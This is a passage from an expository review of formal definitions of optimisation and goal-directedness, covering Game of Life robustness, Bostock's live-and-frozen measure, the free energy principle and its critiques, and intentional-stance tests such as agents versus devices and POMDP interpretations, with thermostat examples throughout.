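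Kumar and Krakovna compare the eater to the ball in the valley. A *block*, a square of four live cells, is more like the bottle cap, because it stays as it is until something hits it. A glider is like the satellite, because it won't resume its old path if something deflects it.

In this definition, all perturbations are present from the start. The context can include a glider that will arrive at step 200, but no cell is changed from outside during the run. This avoids the question of where disturbances come from, although some outside interventions probably have no equivalent inside the game.

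The definition also allows targets that are too easy to reach. If P includes every board that starts with p in it, p reaches P immediately in any context. Kumar and Krakovna therefore look for large sets of contexts and small sets of targets. They consider measuring size by the number of boards, the number of live cells or the length of the shortest description, but find no clearly correct measure. They first listed the empty board as an optimising system because a few stray cells placed on it soon die. They withdrew the example when they realised that stray cells also die in the empty space around any finite pattern, which would make every such pattern an optimising system.

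A pattern is *retargetable* for a list of goals if, for each goal, a small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal, with the same set of contexts for every goal. A *glider gun*, which fires a stream of gliders, is retargetable for four goals, each being to have a glider in a different quarter of the board. Rotating the gun switches between these goals. The rotation changes many cells but takes few words to describe, so whether it is a small change again depends on how change is measured.

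Kumar and Krakovna suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. One can retarget a computer built from Game of Life patterns by changing its input, but a stray glider that alters the input will also retarget it. A thermostat has the same weakness, because turning the dial by accident changes the target temperature just as turning it on purpose does. Locking the dial would protect the target but make it harder to change deliberately. This suggests a practical trade-off more than a law, since a lock with a key would keep other people from turning the dial while still letting the key holder turn it easily.

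### Live and frozen thermostats

Flint's definition covers whole systems, which is why it had no answer about the liver. Bostock (2023), in *Mathematically defined optimization captures a lot of useful information*, measures what one part contributes, and does so without removing it. The method is to make a tiny change to an earlier variable and see how much a later variable changes, once with the part *live*, so that it responds as usual, and once with the part *frozen*, so that it does exactly what it would have done without the change. With logarithms to base 2, the score in bits is

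optimisation = -log2 (change with the part live / change with the part frozen)

Suppose it gets 10 degrees colder outside. With a gain of 0.9, the heated house eventually cools by 1 degree. If the heater were held at its earlier output, the house would cool by 10 degrees. The ratio is 1/10, so the heater scores 3.3 bits. With a gain of 4.9, the house cools by 0.2 degrees and the score is 5.6 bits. Powers's test for a controlled variable makes the same comparison but doesn't turn it into a number.

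A heater on a timer scores 0 because it behaves the same whether live or frozen. As Bostock points out, this is true of any part that the disturbance doesn't affect, so the score depends on information as well as power. In Bostock's simulation, a room starts at 35 degrees with the thermostat set to 25, and the disturbance is a thousandth of a degree. That difference persists indefinitely if the thermostat is frozen, but shrinks towards zero if it is live. Making the heating and cooling unit twice as strong roughly doubles the score. Large swings in the outside temperature don't change the score, because they affect both versions of the room equally.

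The measure handles several cases that cause trouble for comparisons with an absent optimiser. One is a furnace with a backup heater, the kind of case that *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* raises. Freezing the furnace keeps it running at its usual output, so the backup stays off and the furnace gets full credit for its response to the cold. The measure also gives the result Filan wanted for the liver. If a thief empties someone's bank account, the victim may work longer hours, but the liver carries on much as before, so freezing it would hardly affect how the balance recovers. If the disturbance is a change in blood sugar, the liver does respond, and it gets credit for that response.

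One drawback is that the score describes only small changes around what actually happens. If the house with a gain of 0.9 has dropped to 10 degrees, the formula gives 9 degrees of heating per hour, but the furnace can supply only 4. A slightly colder room would get the same 4, so the furnace scores 0 while it runs at full power, even though it is warming the house as fast as it can.

The other drawback is that somebody still has to choose which part to freeze. If we freeze the flow of heat through the walls of an unheated house, a small difference in indoor temperature never fades. If we don't, the difference shrinks by about 10% in an hour. The walls therefore score 0.14 bits for that hour, and the cooling house is again a weak optimiser. Nagel wanted independence of parts as a condition for goal-directedness, which would be one reason to reject this choice, but Bostock's formula doesn't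 include that condition.

### How long does the tendency have to last?

A house can warm up again after someone opens a window only while its heating has fuel. If we sealed any of Flint's examples in a chamber, its power source would eventually run out, its materials would decay, and the chamber would end up full of gas. Strictly speaking, then, nothing is an optimising system for ever. *The ground of optimization* does not treat this as a serious challenge, since physicists often describe steady states without mentioning that they will end, but it offers two possible repairs.

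One option is to assume that an external power source keeps supplying the system. This suits a house connected to a gas main. But the system is then no longer physically closed, and we are holding the gas supply fixed without examining it, as we did with the insulation.

The other option is to set a time horizon T, and require the system to tend towards its target only up to T. The definition then picks out the temperature that the heating maintains only if T is long enough for the house to recover from a disturbance and short enough that the fuel doesn't run out. Suppose an open window has cooled the house whose gain is 0.9 to three degrees below its steady temperature. After someone closes the window, the house needs about 1.8 hours to get back to within half a degree, so if T is ten minutes, it has barely begun to recover. If the house has enough oil for 60 days and T is a year, it ends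 up at the outdoor temperature whatever the thermostat's setting.

Kumar and Krakovna distinguish *achieving* a property, which means having it at some step, from *fixing* it, which means having it at every step after a certain point. An eater on an otherwise empty board fixes its shape, because Life patterns need no fuel and never wear out. A real house can't fix a temperature, because its heating eventually runs out of fuel or breaks down. Achieving a temperature is too weak a requirement, since even an unheated house achieves 20 degrees on an unusually warm January afternoon. The useful requirement for physical systems is between the two. The house must reach the target band from a range of temperatures and stay there, or keep returning, until time T.

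## Does everything that persists pursue a goal?

Over a winter, a heated house is near 20 degrees most of the time. Flint's definition would start from how the house recovers from disturbances and treat its steady temperature as a result. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* instead starts from the fact that a thing is repeatedly found in the same characteristic states, and derives how it must behave. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask, "if things exist, what must they do?" Their answer is that anything with a suitable boundary behaves as if it were inferring the state of its surroundings and acting to stay in the states it expects. If so, persisting and pursuing a goal might be much the same thing.

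### Going downhill in surprisal

The derivation begins with a system whose state x changes partly by rule and partly at random:

dx/dt = f(x) + noise

Here f(x) is the *flow*, the direction and speed at which the state would move without noise. Γ is the strength of the noise, which adds a variance of 2Γ per unit of time. If the system settles down statistically, it has a *steady-state distribution* p(x), which gives the share of time it spends around each state in the long run. Whether it settles down depends on the timescale. A person's temperature may have a steady distribution over a month, but not over a lifetime, because the person grows, ages and dies.

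The *surprisal* of a state is

S(x) = -ln p(x)

so rare states have high surprisal. Its average is the entropy, in units of 1.44 bits because the logarithm is natural. If Γ and Q are constant, the flow splits into two parts:

f = -Γ∇S + Q∇S

∇S points in the direction in which surprisal rises fastest. The Γ term therefore moves the state towards more probable states and offsets the spreading effect of the noise. Q is antisymmetric, so the Q term moves the state around a contour of equal surprisal without making it more probable. This kind of circulation makes a steady state a non-equilibrium one.

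### A bead in a well

Suppose a spring pulls a tiny bead in water towards x = 0, while water molecules knock it about at random. With x in micrometres, time in seconds and Γ = 1, let the equation be

dx/dt = -4x + noise

This is a quadratic well, because the energy stored in the spring rises with the square of the distance. The steady-state distribution is a bell curve centred on 0, with a variance of Γ/4 and a standard deviation of half a micrometre. The surprisal is 2x² plus a constant, so its slope is 4x. Multiplying by -Γ gives -4x, which is the entire flow. There is no circulation, because a line contains no loops.

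If the noise doubles, the bead spreads out more and the surprisal becomes x² plus a constant. Its slope halves to 2x while Γ doubles to 2, so the flow, which is minus their product, is still -4x. The changes cancel because we calculated the surprisal from the flow. We therefore learn nothing new about the bead from knowing that it goes downhill in surprisal. Friston and colleagues accept this, and call the principle "so simple that it is (almost) tautological". They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which no experiment could falsify by itself, although one could falsify a particular model built on it.

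If pursuing a state only means tending to return to it, then the bead pursues the bottom of the well, and Flint's definition would class it with the ball in the valley. Nagel's independence condition excludes the bead, as it does the marble in a bowl. An unheated house in random weather follows the same kind of equation as the bead, so it too moves towards lower surprisal, which for the house means towards the average outdoor temperature. Friston and colleagues reserve the richer reading, on which a thing has something like beliefs, for large systems with an inside of their own, which a bead with one variable lacks.

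### Probable states that are also improbable

With the spring in place, the bead spends about 95% of its time within a micrometre of the bottom, so these states are probable and have low surprisal. An optimiser is supposed to hold *improbable* states, but optimisation power measures improbability using the distribution without the spring. If someone cut the spring and let the bead drift along a channel a millimetre long, it would be in the same two-micrometre stretch about 1 time in 500, so being there is worth 9 bits by Yudkowsky's measure.

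For an organism, the corresponding default would be the same matter without its organisation, and that matter would almost never be in a living state. The free energy principle has no such default, so it can show which states a system tends towards, but not whether anything would otherwise have moved the system away from them.

The free energy principle at first relied on a system's need to stay in a low-entropy configuration despite forces that would disperse it, according to *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021). Friston and colleagues now call it "disingenuous" to say that the principle explains how living things resist the second law. That law concerns closed systems, and nothing in the derivation requires low entropy, so the principle applies to candle flames as much as to people. They suggest that living things are *precise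 particles*, large enough for random fluctuations to average out, so that they respond predictably to their surroundings. But planets are also large and predictable, so precision alone doesn't distinguish living things.

### From a boundary to beliefs

To get from surprisal to beliefs, the theory divides a system's variables into internal ones, external ones and a boundary. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes the internal and external variables independent:

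p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

The blanket consists of *sensory* states, which internal states don't influence directly, and *active* states, which external states don't influence directly. Friston and colleagues treat a cell's membrane as sensory and the protein filaments beneath it as active. In a thermostat with integral action, the thermometer reading would be sensory, the heater's output would be active, and the running total would be internal. The room and the weather would be external.

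Now let each internal state stand for a probability distribution q over the external states. The *variational free energy* is

F = surprisal of the blanket + D(q ‖ p(external | blanket))

D is the same divergence that Garrabrant's measure uses. It is never negative, so F is never less than the surprisal.

Suppose a thermometer reads "low" a quarter of the time, and there is frost outside 90% of those times. If we treat the reading as the whole blanket, a low reading has a surprisal of 2 bits. If the internal state stands for even odds of frost, the divergence is 0.74 bits and F is 2.74. If the internal state changes to stand for a 90% chance of frost, F falls to 2. No further change to the internal state can lower F, but turning up the heating can, because a "normal" reading occurs three quarters of the time and has a surprisal of only 0.42 bits.

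The claim about inference is that an observer can read the most likely internal states as tracking what the blanket implies about the external states, provided that different blanket states have different most likely internal states. Each blanket state also has a conditional distribution over external states, so we can pair each most likely internal state with the distribution for the same blanket state and define q as that distribution. The divergence is then zero, F equals the surprisal, and a flow that decreases surprisal also decreases F.

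Friston and colleagues point out that one could swap the labels and give the same description of external states tracking internal ones. The room and the weather would then be inferring the thermostat's running total. This suggests that "inference" here means a reliable correspondence across a boundary, which is much less than we usually mean by having a belief.

They also ask whether the reading is "just teleological window-dressing". They reply that, for smooth noise, the equations for the most likely internal path match those of a Bayesian filter, a standard algorithm for estimating something hidden from a stream of noisy measurements. The match is a real mathematical result, though for non-linear systems it relies on an approximation that holds only over short times.

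### Treating preferences as expectations

*Active inference* turns the principle into a method for building agents. A modeller writes down a *generative model*, which gives the probabilities of external states and of the readings they produce. The modeller gives high probability to the states the agent is supposed to prefer, then computes the actions that lower free energy. The agent therefore acts to make its expectations come true.

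For a heating system, the model might be a bell curve centred on 20 degrees. Surprisal then rises with the square of the gap between the room's temperature and 20. Making the heating proportional to the slope of the surprisal gives the proportional controller again. The model's most probable temperature is 20, but with a gain of 0.9 and 0 degrees outside, the house's steady-state distribution is centred on 18.

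So "expected state" has two meanings, and the choice between them affects what counts as a system's goal. If the goal is whatever the system's steady-state distribution favours, the two houses stuck at 10 degrees have the same goal while the cold lasts, despite their different thermostat settings. A generative model can distinguish the two goals, but then the goal comes from the model somebody wrote down, or from something inside the system that plays the same role, rather than from the system's persistence alone.

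An agent of this kind chooses between plans using *expected free energy*, the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the outcomes a plan would lead to and the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the external states. In a simulation that Friston and colleagues describe, an agent looks at a picture that could be an upright, inverted or rotated face. It makes eight eye movements, choosing each to reduce its uncertainty, and becomes increasingly confident that the face is upright.

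Treating preferences as probabilities has the odd consequence that an agent may choose a plan that sometimes produces the outcome it likes less. Suppose the model gives a warm house 90% and a cold one 10%. A plan that keeps the house warm nine days in ten matches this exactly and has no risk, whereas one that keeps it warm every day has a risk of 0.15 bits. The agent therefore picks the first plan unless that plan's ambiguity is at least 0.15 bits higher. Wentworth's equivalence between utility and description length avoids this because it counts the entropy of the outcomes as well as the divergence.

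### Does the mathematics hold?

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examined the original derivation and found that the literature used two definitions of a Markov blanket. The first requires that internal and external variables influence each other only through the blanket. The second requires that they be statistically independent in the steady state, given the blanket. They proved that neither definition implies the other. One of their examples, with four variables, meets the first definition, but the internal and external variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 after conditioning on the blanket.

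Suppose a thermostat keeps a running total that depends on readings from hours ago, and its heater responds so slowly that the present output doesn't reveal the total. Those readings depended on the weather at the time, which is related to the weather now. The total can therefore carry information about the weather that the present reading and heater output lack.

Biehl and colleagues also gave counterexamples to the argument's central theorem. In some cases, no suitable q exists that depends only on the internal states. In others, one exists but can be arbitrarily far from the distribution that correct inference would give.

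Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, replied that of the critique's observations, "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They restricted the principle to systems that satisfy both definitions, and acknowledged that early versions had not made this restriction explicit. They also set out conditions on the flow that ensure a system satisfies both, including that no circulation couples internal or active states to sensory or external ones. On q, they replied that free energy only has to be an upper limit on surprisal, and that the critique had overlooked the role of the *expected* internal state for a given blanket.

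An upper limit that can be arbitrarily loose is weak evidence of inference, so the reply depends on the newer definition of q. Biehl and colleagues had already commented on that definition, which they consider a different proposal, unaffected by their counterexamples. Under this definition, the internal state that carries the "belief" is a function of the blanket. The actual internal states can't predict the outside any better than the blanket does, so it is unclear why we should attribute the belief to them.

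Aguilera and colleagues studied linear systems with weak connections, the simplest that could satisfy the restrictions, and found that they do so only for a narrow range of parameters. Removing the circulation that the restrictions forbid forces neighbouring parts to influence each other symmetrically, whereas an organism and its surroundings usually affect each other quite differently.

Their other objection is that the derivation confuses the average of a rate of change with the rate of change of an average. In a long, steady record of a room's temperature, the room is sometimes cooling when it is at exactly 19 degrees, because someone has opened a window, and sometimes warming up again. The average rate of change at 19 degrees is zero, although the temperature is almost always changing. In the symmetric systems that meet the conditions, Aguilera and colleagues found that the average flow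 of external states is roughly zero while the most likely external state keeps changing. Free energy is then little help in predicting what the system will do next, because the average discards the system's history.

Supporters of the principle conceded part of this critique. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agreed that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but argued that the critics misinterpreted surprisal and free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, called the critics' derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle, and conjectured that a version about whole paths would restore its explanatory power.

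Friston and colleagues give a version of this kind. If inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket, their paths are independent given the starting state and the blanket's complete history. That solves the thermostat's problem, since someone who knows every past reading learns nothing more about the weather from the running total. It also makes blankets easier to find, so the principle covers more systems. This puts it on firmer mathematical ground but makes it less useful for picking out the systems with goals.

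### Is the blanket a real boundary?

Markov blankets come from statistics, where they identify the variables needed to predict another variable. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga et al., 2021) objects to using them to settle where an agent ends and its environment begins. Baltieri (2021), a co-author, explains that the paper separates "Pearl blankets", the original tool for analysing a model, from a later use that seems to treat blankets as real boundaries. A blanket in a model doesn't establish that the world has a boundary there.

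In many models, the present state of a system makes its past and future independent. The present is then a Markov blanket, but it is not a boundary like an organism's skin. Friston and colleagues exclude this case by considering only blankets of the steady-state distribution. They define a "thing" as whatever has such a blanket, so things have blankets by definition. Whether a particular animal is a thing in this sense is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on which variables the modeller includes.

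Commentators disagree about how much of the theory survives. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, prefer a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". According to *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022), even someone who accepts the later use should doubt that blankets play the role the theory's supporters give them.

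### How far ahead does the model reach?

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, try to separate agents from other persisting things by the *temporal depth* of their generative models, meaning how far these models reach into the past or future. They allow that a cooling cup of tea is goal-directed in a minimal sense, since it approaches the temperature of the room. But the tea only responds to what is happening to it, and they put evolution and the weather in the same class. An animal can also compare the consequences of actions it hasn't taken, so its behaviour minimises expected free energy too. It can therefore have a goal that it never reaches.

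Beni and Friston connect this kind of agency to a structure in which active states don't influence internal states directly. A system with this structure can learn about its actions only from their sensory effects, and its model can include those actions among the hidden causes. But even a thermostat has this structure, because its heater affects the running total only through the room and the thermometer.

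Temporal depth is more demanding. Suppose one house has an ordinary thermostat, and another has a controller that simulates several heating schedules for the next day and picks the best. Both keep the temperature near 20 degrees, but only the controller's model has temporal depth. The difference is real only if the simulation takes place in the controller, because an observer could describe the thermostat, or even the bead, with a model that extends a week ahead. One way to check would be to feed both systems a false forecast of frost. The controller would start heating early, while the thermostat would do nothing until the room cooled.

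## When does a system count as having beliefs and goals?

One can describe a thermostat as if it planned a week ahead, but the description predicts nothing that a simpler one would miss. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made this kind of usefulness the test for whether something has beliefs and goals. Dennett distinguishes three strategies, or *stances*, for predicting what a system will do:

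- The *physical stance* starts from what the system is made of and applies the laws of physics. For a heated house, that means following the heat through the walls and the current through the thermostat's wires.
- The *design stance* assumes that the system works as designed. Someone who knows what a thermostat is for can predict that the heating will come on below 20 degrees, without knowing whether there is a metal strip or a chip inside.
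- The *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" it is at 17, so it turns on the heating.

The design and intentional stances save work but can fail where physics would not, for example when a wire has come loose. Dennett holds that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires, and there is no further question about whether it *really* has them. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argues that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anybody has found that description. On this view, goals are real patterns in behaviour wherever ascribing them makes prediction easier.

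Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so physics describes it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "heat when it is colder than the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a computer that plays the board game Go, for which they use the policy network of DeepMind's AlphaGo, which picks good moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would mostly be a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

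### Every behaviour maximises something

If having a goal means maximising a utility function, then everything has one. Shah makes this argument in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), replying to a line of thought about advanced AI. According to that line of thought, a system that doesn't maximise expected utility must be using a strategy that some other strategy beats, so very capable systems will look like utility maximisers. Shah objects that this tells us nothing about whether they have goals. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and define

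U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

The system scores 1, the maximum, at every step. A furnace that runs on a broken timer and a robot that only twitches each maximise their own version of U.

The construction needs a small change if actions affect how long the system lasts. A robot that breaks after twitching for 10 steps scores 10, but it could score more by pausing once to tighten a screw and then twitching for another 100 steps. The pause no longer helps if U is changed to give no points after the first departure from the pattern.

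The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't remove the problem, because most of its conditions concern gambles. When every action has a known result, it requires only that preferences aren't circular. An observer can always meet that requirement by ranking what the system did above everything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that this works for any history of behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, still disputes Shah's conclusion about AI. Some force could push systems towards having goals even if U is trivial, but we would still need a way to recognise those goals.

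One remedy is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* assigns values only to the final state. Suppose a controller choosing a house's temperature at the end of the night picks 20 degrees over 19, 21 over 20, and 19 over 21. No values for the three temperatures are consistent with all three choices, so the controller isn't pursuing a final temperature. With this restriction, the claim that a system maximises utility can be false, provided we also exclude a utility function that rates every temperature the same. But the restriction also excludes some real goals, such as keeping the house warm *throughout* the night.

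Another remedy is to require a simple utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses a connection between coherence and goals. It argues that the twitching robot does maximise something, but calling it a maximiser doesn't help us predict it more efficiently.

### Making the goal pay for itself

Yudkowsky had already proposed a test of this kind. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, stating a mind's goal and its power should make the description of what happens shorter overall. Otherwise, treating the system as an optimiser doesn't improve predictions.

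Suppose a coin lands heads 100 times in a row. Listing the results takes 100 bits. The description "something wants heads and always gets it" conveys the same results in 20 bits (an invented figure), saving 80 bits. If only 90 tosses had landed heads, identifying the failures would take about 47 more bits, reducing the saving to 33.

By this test alone, the coin that always lands heads has a goal. Yudkowsky therefore adds a second requirement, that there is no better description that leaves out the goal. "The coin always lands heads" might take only 10 bits, because it doesn't mention wanting or power. It predicts the same results in fewer bits, so there is no reason to ascribe a goal to the coin.

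Suppose 30 coin tosses give a random-looking string, and somebody suggests that a mind wanted exactly that string. This hypothesis saves the 30 bits needed to describe the tosses, but naming the string that the mind wanted also takes 30 bits, and claiming that there is a mind takes more. Shah's U fails in the same way, because stating it requires specifying what the system would do after every possible history, which is already a complete description of the system's behaviour.

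Yudkowsky compares the test to making a profit. An observer uses some evidence to establish that there is an optimiser, some to work out its goal and some to estimate its power, and only the evidence left over counts as profit. In the coin example, establishing the hypothesis uses up the first 20 heads.

Describing a system as having a goal is most likely to be worthwhile when disturbances make the intermediate steps hard to predict but the outcome stays within a narrow range. If children keep opening the windows of a heated house, a log of when the furnace ran would be long and irregular, but "near 20 degrees" would still be a short and accurate prediction of the temperature. The house is still a borderline case because the thermostat's rule is just as short, whereas nobody has an equally short and usable rule for a chess champion's moves.

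### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues express the comparison as a probability. They compare two classes of explanation for a system that receives an input and gives an output at each step. A *device* is any rule that gives the probability of each output from the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* has a utility function and, apart from occasional errors, chooses the actions that maximise utility in its environment.

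Each class has many members, so the calculation averages over them:

M_d = sum over devices of (prior weight × probability of the observed outputs)

M_g = sum over goals of (prior weight × probability of the observed outputs)

The *prior weight* is how plausible a device or goal is before any observations. To find the probability of the outputs given a goal, one first works out the best actions for that goal. The agent takes one of them with probability 1 - ε and some other action with probability ε, and the formula averages over all values of ε. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, then

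P(agent | trajectory) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Ideally, a device whose shortest program is L bits long would have a weight of 2^-L, so each extra bit would halve its plausibility. But a general planning program is itself a device. If it is c bits long, any agent can be rewritten as a device using c extra bits, so the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2^c to 1. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a prior that also penalises devices for slow calculation. Because this prior doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily.

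The experiments used a simpler version. A triangle moves up, down, left or right through a maze with walls and four coloured balloons, which are the possible goals. A device responds only to its last move and what is directly in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible deterministic rules. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each class assigns to the moves, so a lower value means a better fit. Each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

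| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
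| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The triangle that changes goals counts as an agent only if the model allows goals to change. If the model doesn't allow this, the agent score is 92.1 and the device explanation scores better.

These verdicts match common sense, but the probability doesn't measure how goal-directed the triangle is. The direct route to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 for "agent". The clumsy route to the blue balloon gives about 98,000 to 1, because it is longer and harder to explain as a series of reactions. In the random case, the device explanation has a probability of 92%, yet giving each move a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than either class. The formula compares only the two classes, so one of them can get a high probability even when neither explains the moves well.

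The verdicts also depend on which candidates the observer includes. "Stay close to a wall" isn't on the list of goals, so the observer couldn't have labelled the wall-following triangle an "agent" for pursuing it. The agent models also have information about the whole maze, while a device has information about only one cell.

The list of four goals prevents the triviality problem. Naming one of them takes 2 bits, whereas specifying a full device rule takes 48. If the observer added a utility function like Shah's for every device rule, each would need about as many bits as the rule it copied, so describing the system by its goal would have no advantage over describing it as a device.

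However, a short list of goals doesn't settle how rational the system is. *Policy Alignment* summarises work by Stuart Armstrong on inferring what people want. Because people make mistakes, an observer has to estimate both their goals and their rationality, and can then assign them any goals. Similarly, an observer could say that a thermostat wants 20 degrees and chooses the best actions, or that it wants to avoid 20 degrees and always chooses the worst. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour. A theorem in *humans have no values* shows that simplicity doesn't single out the sensible description, because switching to a perverse one adds at most a fixed number of bits.

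The maze experiment has this problem to a small degree. Its formula averages over every error rate from 0 to 100%, so it treats 100 errors in 100 steps as being as regular as none. A triangle that consistently avoided the best step towards the red balloon could therefore count as an agent whose goal was the red balloon.

### Can its states be read as beliefs?

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test that doesn't compare predictions. They assume that we already know how the system works inside, and ask whether we can consistently interpret its states as beliefs and its outputs as rational choices. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the true situation is hidden. It specifies the hidden states, how actions change them, what readings they produce and how much reward each action earns. A machine counts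 as solving a given POMDP if there is a map from its internal states to probability distributions over the hidden states, such that

- after each input, the machine's new state maps to the belief that Bayes' rule gives from the old one;
- the machine's output is always the best action for its current belief.

An agent is then a machine *together with* such an interpretation.

Suppose someone may have left a window open overnight. Every minute, a draught sensor reports "open" or "shut", and a controller adds 1 to a counter for "open" and subtracts 1 for "shut". The controller turns the heating off whenever the counter is above zero. To interpret the controller, we can assume the sensor is right nine times in ten and treat a count of n as odds of 9^n to 1 that the window is open. A count of 0 then means 50%, 1 means 90% and 2 means 98.8%. Adding 1 to the count multiplies the odds by 9 and subtracting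 1 divides them by 9, as Bayes' rule requires for "open" and "shut" readings.

For the second condition, suppose that a minute of heating earns 2 points if the window is shut and loses 1 if it is open, while leaving the heating off earns nothing. If the window is equally likely to be open or shut, heating earns half a point on average, so the heating should be on. At a count of 1, heating loses 0.7 points on average, so it should be off. The controller therefore solves this POMDP, even though it contains no probabilities and never receives points.

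The test requires the controller's beliefs to be consistent but not true, so it can have beliefs about a window even if the house has none. The result depends only on the machine itself. This allows for systems that make mistakes, which was difficult under behavioural definitions. A torpedo that follows a noisy decoy can have a false belief about where the ship is and act sensibly on it. In the free energy principle, by contrast, the model comes from the system's actual surroundings, so Biehl and Virgo point out that it cannot differ from them.

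However, the controller also meets both conditions under other interpretations. If we assume the sensor is right eight times in ten, a count of n means odds of 4^n to 1, and both conditions still hold. They hold for any reliability above two thirds, so nothing in the controller determines how confident it is that the window is open.

Shah's trick also works here. Let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's own state, so that the machine always has full information about it, and let the reward be 1 for whatever the machine does in that state. The beliefs of any deterministic machine then update correctly, and its every action is the best one. The definition includes rewards for actions, so it does not exclude this case.

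In another respect the test is too strict, because it requires exact Bayesian updating. A real counter has a maximum. If this one stops at 5, another "open" reading no longer changes the state, but under Bayes' rule the odds should rise again. The natural interpretation of the controller then fails because of a limit that might never affect the heating. Biehl and Virgo say they chose their assumptions for precision, not for how well they describe living organisms.

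### Mixing belief with desire

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) also ignore the system's internal workings. They assume that an observer knows the system's *policy*, the probability of each action after any sequence of inputs, including sequences that have never occurred. The observer then looks for a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that responds to actions with sensor readings and a success signal that the system can't see. If the policy maximises the probability of at least one success in that environment, the observer may attribute that environment to the system as its state of mind.

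They call this state of mind *normative-epistemic* because it describes both what the system believes about the world and what it wants from the world. The two are hard to separate. Suppose a robot has to get a message to a person at least once, but can't tell whether it has succeeded. Its first call has a 90% chance of being heard. The person goes to the kitchen if they hear it and otherwise stays in the garden. The robot can make one more call, to either place.

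The person is probably in the kitchen, but a second call there can succeed only if the first one did, so the overall chance of success stays at 90%. Calling the garden raises it to 100%. The best policy is therefore to act as if the person were certainly in the garden.

McGregor and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal for a teleo-environment is also optimal, after each step, for an updated one, provided that the update assumes no success has occurred yet. They call this update *value-laden filtering*. It resembles Bayes' rule, but it assumes a failure that the system hasn't observed and that may not have happened.

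An observer who prefers ordinary Bayesian beliefs can instead attribute a different goal to the robot, one in which only the first success counts. On this account, the robot believes that the person is probably in the kitchen, but doesn't care about reaching someone who already has the message. Both accounts predict the same calls, so even an observer who knew everything about the robot's behaviour couldn't tell whether it believes the person is in the garden.

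Every system counts as having beliefs and goals, if only in an empty sense, because all policies are equally good in an environment where success is impossible. A stricter test is whether a policy is the *only* best one for some teleo-environment, which is true if and only if the policy is deterministic. A policy that chooses at random is a mixture of deterministic policies, and whenever the mixture is optimal, each of them is too. For a deterministic policy, an observer can imagine an environment where any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible. This is the repaired version of Shah's U, now a theorem about all deterministic systems.

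### What limited memory changes

Real systems can't carry out every possible policy, so McGregor and colleagues also compare a system with only those that share its limits, such as a lack of memory. A policy is optimal within such a class if no other policy in the class does better.

Value-laden filtering still works for some of these classes. It works if, for any two policies in the class, the class also contains one that follows the first until a particular history has occurred and then switches to the second. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, show what can go wrong otherwise with a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits, but can't remember whether one has already gone by. A driver who always exits takes the first, and one who never exits misses both. Leaving at each exit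 with probability p succeeds with probability (1 - p)p, which is highest at p = 1/2. So the best memoryless policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

Once the driver has passed the first exit, the next exit is certainly the right one, but the driver doesn't know this and tosses the coin again. The driver's policy was the best available for the original problem, but not for the updated one. An observer can explain the driver's behaviour by a goal and a poor memory, but not by beliefs that update correctly from step to step.

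The example also shows that limiting the available policies can make a goal more informative. A single goal picks out the coin toss uniquely among memoryless policies, though no goal does so when all policies are allowed.

### Prediction or consistency?

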